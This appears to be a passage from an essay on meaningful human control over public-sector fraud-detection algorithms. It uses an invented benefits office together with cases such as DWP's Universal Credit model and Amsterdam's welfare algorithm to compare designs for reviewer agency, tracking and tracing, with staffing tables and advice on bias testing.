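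**Tracing.** The supplier's engineers found the problem with addresses in their own tests, but they assume the reviewers will sort it out and think the office alone is responsible for how it uses the program. The head of the office's fraud department accepts that she must answer for the results. But nobody has told her about the problem, and the contract doesn't let her see which data the program uses or test it herself, so she isn't in a position to understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require one person to understand both the program and their own responsibility for its results, so tracing fails.

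The engineers' assumption is common. The EDPS describes how the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, relied on doctors to catch its errors. Many of the doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

DWP's experience shows that good human review doesn't necessarily make up for a model that selects the wrong people to review. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), DWP's fairness assessment, compares how often the model referred people in each group with how often a human then found fraud. The model was more likely to refer people who weren't UK nationals, but officials were no more likely to reject their requests after a referral. It also referred people in some age groups more often than those in the comparison group, and those referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP decided to retrain the model.

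DWP also decided to keep using the model in the meantime, partly because a human always makes the decision. That is a reasonable protection against wrongful refusals, but it doesn't protect people from unnecessary checks. For legitimate requests, the harm from these checks seems fairly small, with a median delay of one day. The method also has a weakness, because DWP counts a referral as correct when an official refuses the payment. If officials shared the model's bias against a group, they would refuse that group more often, and the model's referrals would appear justified.

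### The same office with a tested rule and no reviewers

Now suppose the office gets rid of both the program and the reviewers and looks only for undeclared wages, using a single rule. If payroll records show that the claimant earned more than the benefit's income limit in the month of the claim, software refuses the claim. Otherwise, it pays.

The office names an official who is responsible for the rule. Before the test, she decides that the rule may be wrong in at most 0.5% of claims. The assessor tries it on 600 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, so the true error rate is no higher than 0.5%, at 95% confidence. Changing a claimant's name or past addresses doesn't change the result, and changing the claimant's wages changes it exactly when it should. When the official lowers the income limit in a test copy, the decisions change accordingly. The arrangement passes tracking, although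 an error rate of 0.5% would still mean 300 wrong decisions a year.

It also passes tracing. The official correctly predicts the rule's decision in nine out of ten difficult claims. She knows that it goes wrong when an employer reports wages in the wrong month, she can switch it off the same day, and she accepts that claimants may blame her for its mistakes. Naming her would not have been enough to pass. For example, DWP's public record lists the senior responsible owner of its model by job title, so an assessor can learn from it whom to interview but not what that person understands.

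The system now fails the agency test completely, because no operator handles a claim. Suppose a claimant's employer pays her three months of overdue wages at once. Her income for that month is over the limit, so the software refuses her claim. A reviewer could have found out about the overdue wages in a five-minute phone call. She can appeal, and the person who hears her appeal will need meaningful agency, but she may have to manage without the money until then. The office would also have to check whether the law allows software to refuse claims on its own.

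So the verdicts are the reverse of those for the reviewers and the faulty program. The rule passes tracking partly because the office has narrowed its aim to undeclared wages, so this result doesn't make the rule better overall. If the office still wanted to catch people who invent a rent or conceal a partner, an assessor would have to fail the rule on tracking because it doesn't respond to those facts.

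### Designing a version that passes both tests

The office can combine the strengths of these arrangements. It goes back to a program that selects claims for reviewers, but makes five changes:

- The supplier tells the office which data the program uses and how it fails, and lets the office test it.
- The supplier retrains the program without past addresses, and the office uses it only if it passes new paired tests.
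- A named official understands the program, answers for it and can change or stop it.
- Each year, reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged claims as well as the 3,000 flagged ones.
- Reviewers record a decision before they learn whether the program flagged the claim and why. They then report anything wrong with the flag to the official.

DWP already does something similar to the last two. Its officials receive a mixture of high-risk requests and requests from a control group, without a risk rating or being told that the model made the referral. This should make it harder for them to assume the worst about a claimant. But an official who never learns why the model referred somebody can't report that the reason was bad. Revealing the reason after the official has recorded a decision avoids most of this problem.

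Removing past addresses may not be enough, because the program could use other information in their place, such as how long ago the claimant registered with a local doctor. The new paired tests therefore have to vary this information too, and the office should repeat them while the program is in use. Amsterdam revised its welfare-fraud algorithm after tests showed bias. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), some biases, including one against women, remained in a real-world pilot, and the city eventually scrapped the system.

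The office's new arrangement would take about 10,750 hours a year:

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing flagged claims | 3,000 × 2.5 hours | 7,500 |
| Reviewing a random sample of the rest | 1,000 × 2.5 hours | 2,500 |
| Deciding fictional test claims | 100 × 2.5 hours | 250 |
| Running paired tests | 800 × 15 minutes | 200 |
| The named official's work | 50 weeks × 6 hours | 300 |
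| Total | | 10,750 |

This is 3,250 hours (about 43%) more than the original 7,500. Reviewers work 10,250 of these hours, so the office needs seven reviewers instead of five.

If the office can't afford two more reviewers, it could flag fewer claims. The random sample and the fictional claims take 2,750 hours, which leaves 4,750 hours, enough for 1,900 flagged claims. The office would probably miss some fraud that it now catches. Alternatively, it could keep all 4,100 claims and cut the time for each from 2.5 hours to about 1 hour 50 minutes. This would be worse, because the average claim needs almost 2.5 hours and the reviewers would start to lose their agency.

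The office can use the random sample to estimate how much fraud it misses. If reviewers find ten fraudulent claims among the 1,000, there are probably between about 270 and 1,050 among the 57,000. Reviewers can also look at what the ten have in common, which may reveal a new kind of fraud. But 990 honest people wait a little longer for their money because the office happened to pick them. The office should count this delay as a drawback of the design.

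The EDPS warns that when only a sample is reviewed, people outside it may suffer errors that nobody notices, and that reviewers often see sampled decisions only after they have taken effect. The invented office avoids the delay by reviewing its sample before payment. It pays every claim it doesn't review, so nobody outside the sample loses a benefit. The EDPS also suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The office could add some claims that only just escaped a flag, but it should analyse them separately, because counting them with the rest of the sample would make fraud look more common than it is.

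If the new program passes its tests, the three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Reviewers and a faulty program | A tested rule without reviewers | Reviewers, a tested program and a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Passes for 3,000 claims | Fails | Passes for 4,000 claims |
| Tracking | Fails | Passes, for undeclared wages only | Passes, while repeated tests stay within the limit |
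| Tracing | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Staff hours a year | 7,500 | About 500, plus appeals | 10,750 |

The combined arrangement leaves about 56,000 claims unread by any person. It still gives the office what it wanted from its reviewers, because a person with meaningful agency makes every decision to refuse a benefit. An office that wanted a person to consider every claim, including those it pays, would need the 100 reviewers.

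### Mistakes in assessment

An assessor who examines only the job description can easily miss how much time reviewers have for the work. The staffing plan provides five reviewers with 1,500 hours each. If managers regularly move two of them to the telephone helpline, only 4,500 hours remain, or 1.5 hours per flagged claim. The job description would stay the same, so only the log would show the change. The EDPS also recommends auditing whether operators suffer from too many alerts and whether their organisation encourages them to challenge the system.

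Instructions to be fair aren't good evidence of fairness either. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, on decisions about hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that feature. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests before fairness. An assessor of the benefits office should therefore ask what managers reward. If managers praise reviewers for saving money, some reviewers may refuse doubtful claims that they ought to pay.

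Another mistake is to average the scores across criteria. Suppose an assessor gives one reviewer 5 out of 5 for time, competence and information but 0 for authority, and gives a colleague 3 for each. The first reviewer has the higher average, 3.75 against 3, but can't change any decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat their four properties of meaningful human control similarly. Each is a matter of degree, and improving any of them gives people more control, but a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control.

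An average would also hide a mismatch between a person's responsibility and power. In the original arrangement, the head of the fraud department had full responsibility for the program, little authority over it and almost no ability to find its faults. An assessor who also averaged the two standards might conclude that the office's excellent reviewers made up for her position, but they couldn't tell her about faults they didn't know about.

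Assessors also tend to test only the cases that people review, because those have good records. These cases can reveal some faults in the selection. Suppose 900 of the 3,000 flagged claimants had at least four past addresses, and reviewers found fraud in 90 of those claims, or 10%. Among the other 2,100 flagged claims, they found it in 510, or 24%. This strongly suggests that the program was too quick to flag people who had moved often. But assessors could not have learned from the flagged claims how much fraud the office was missing among people who had always lived in one place.

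Even the right sample may lack the necessary data. Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could measure, because too few of the people its model referred had answered the optional questions about the others. A finding of no disparity by age would therefore not have been evidence about race or disability. An assessor should list the groups for which there was no test, so that nobody mistakes missing evidence for evidence of no disparity.

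Finally, passing both tests doesn't prove that the policy is just. Suppose the legislature orders the office to stop a family's benefits for a year if they fail to declare £20 of income. The combined arrangement could apply this rule with careful reviewers, a well-tested program and an official who fully understands both. Its decisions would respond to the legislature's reasons, and somebody would answer for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under control and still serve a bad goal.

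The reviewers' authority to decide whether somebody broke the rule doesn't normally include authority to replace the rule. If they refused to apply the penalty whenever they thought it cruel, some families would keep their benefits, others would lose them because they got a stricter reviewer, and the office's decisions would no longer follow the law. An assessor who thinks the penalty is too harsh should object to the penalty, and shouldn't fail the system for lacking agency or control, since it lacks neither.
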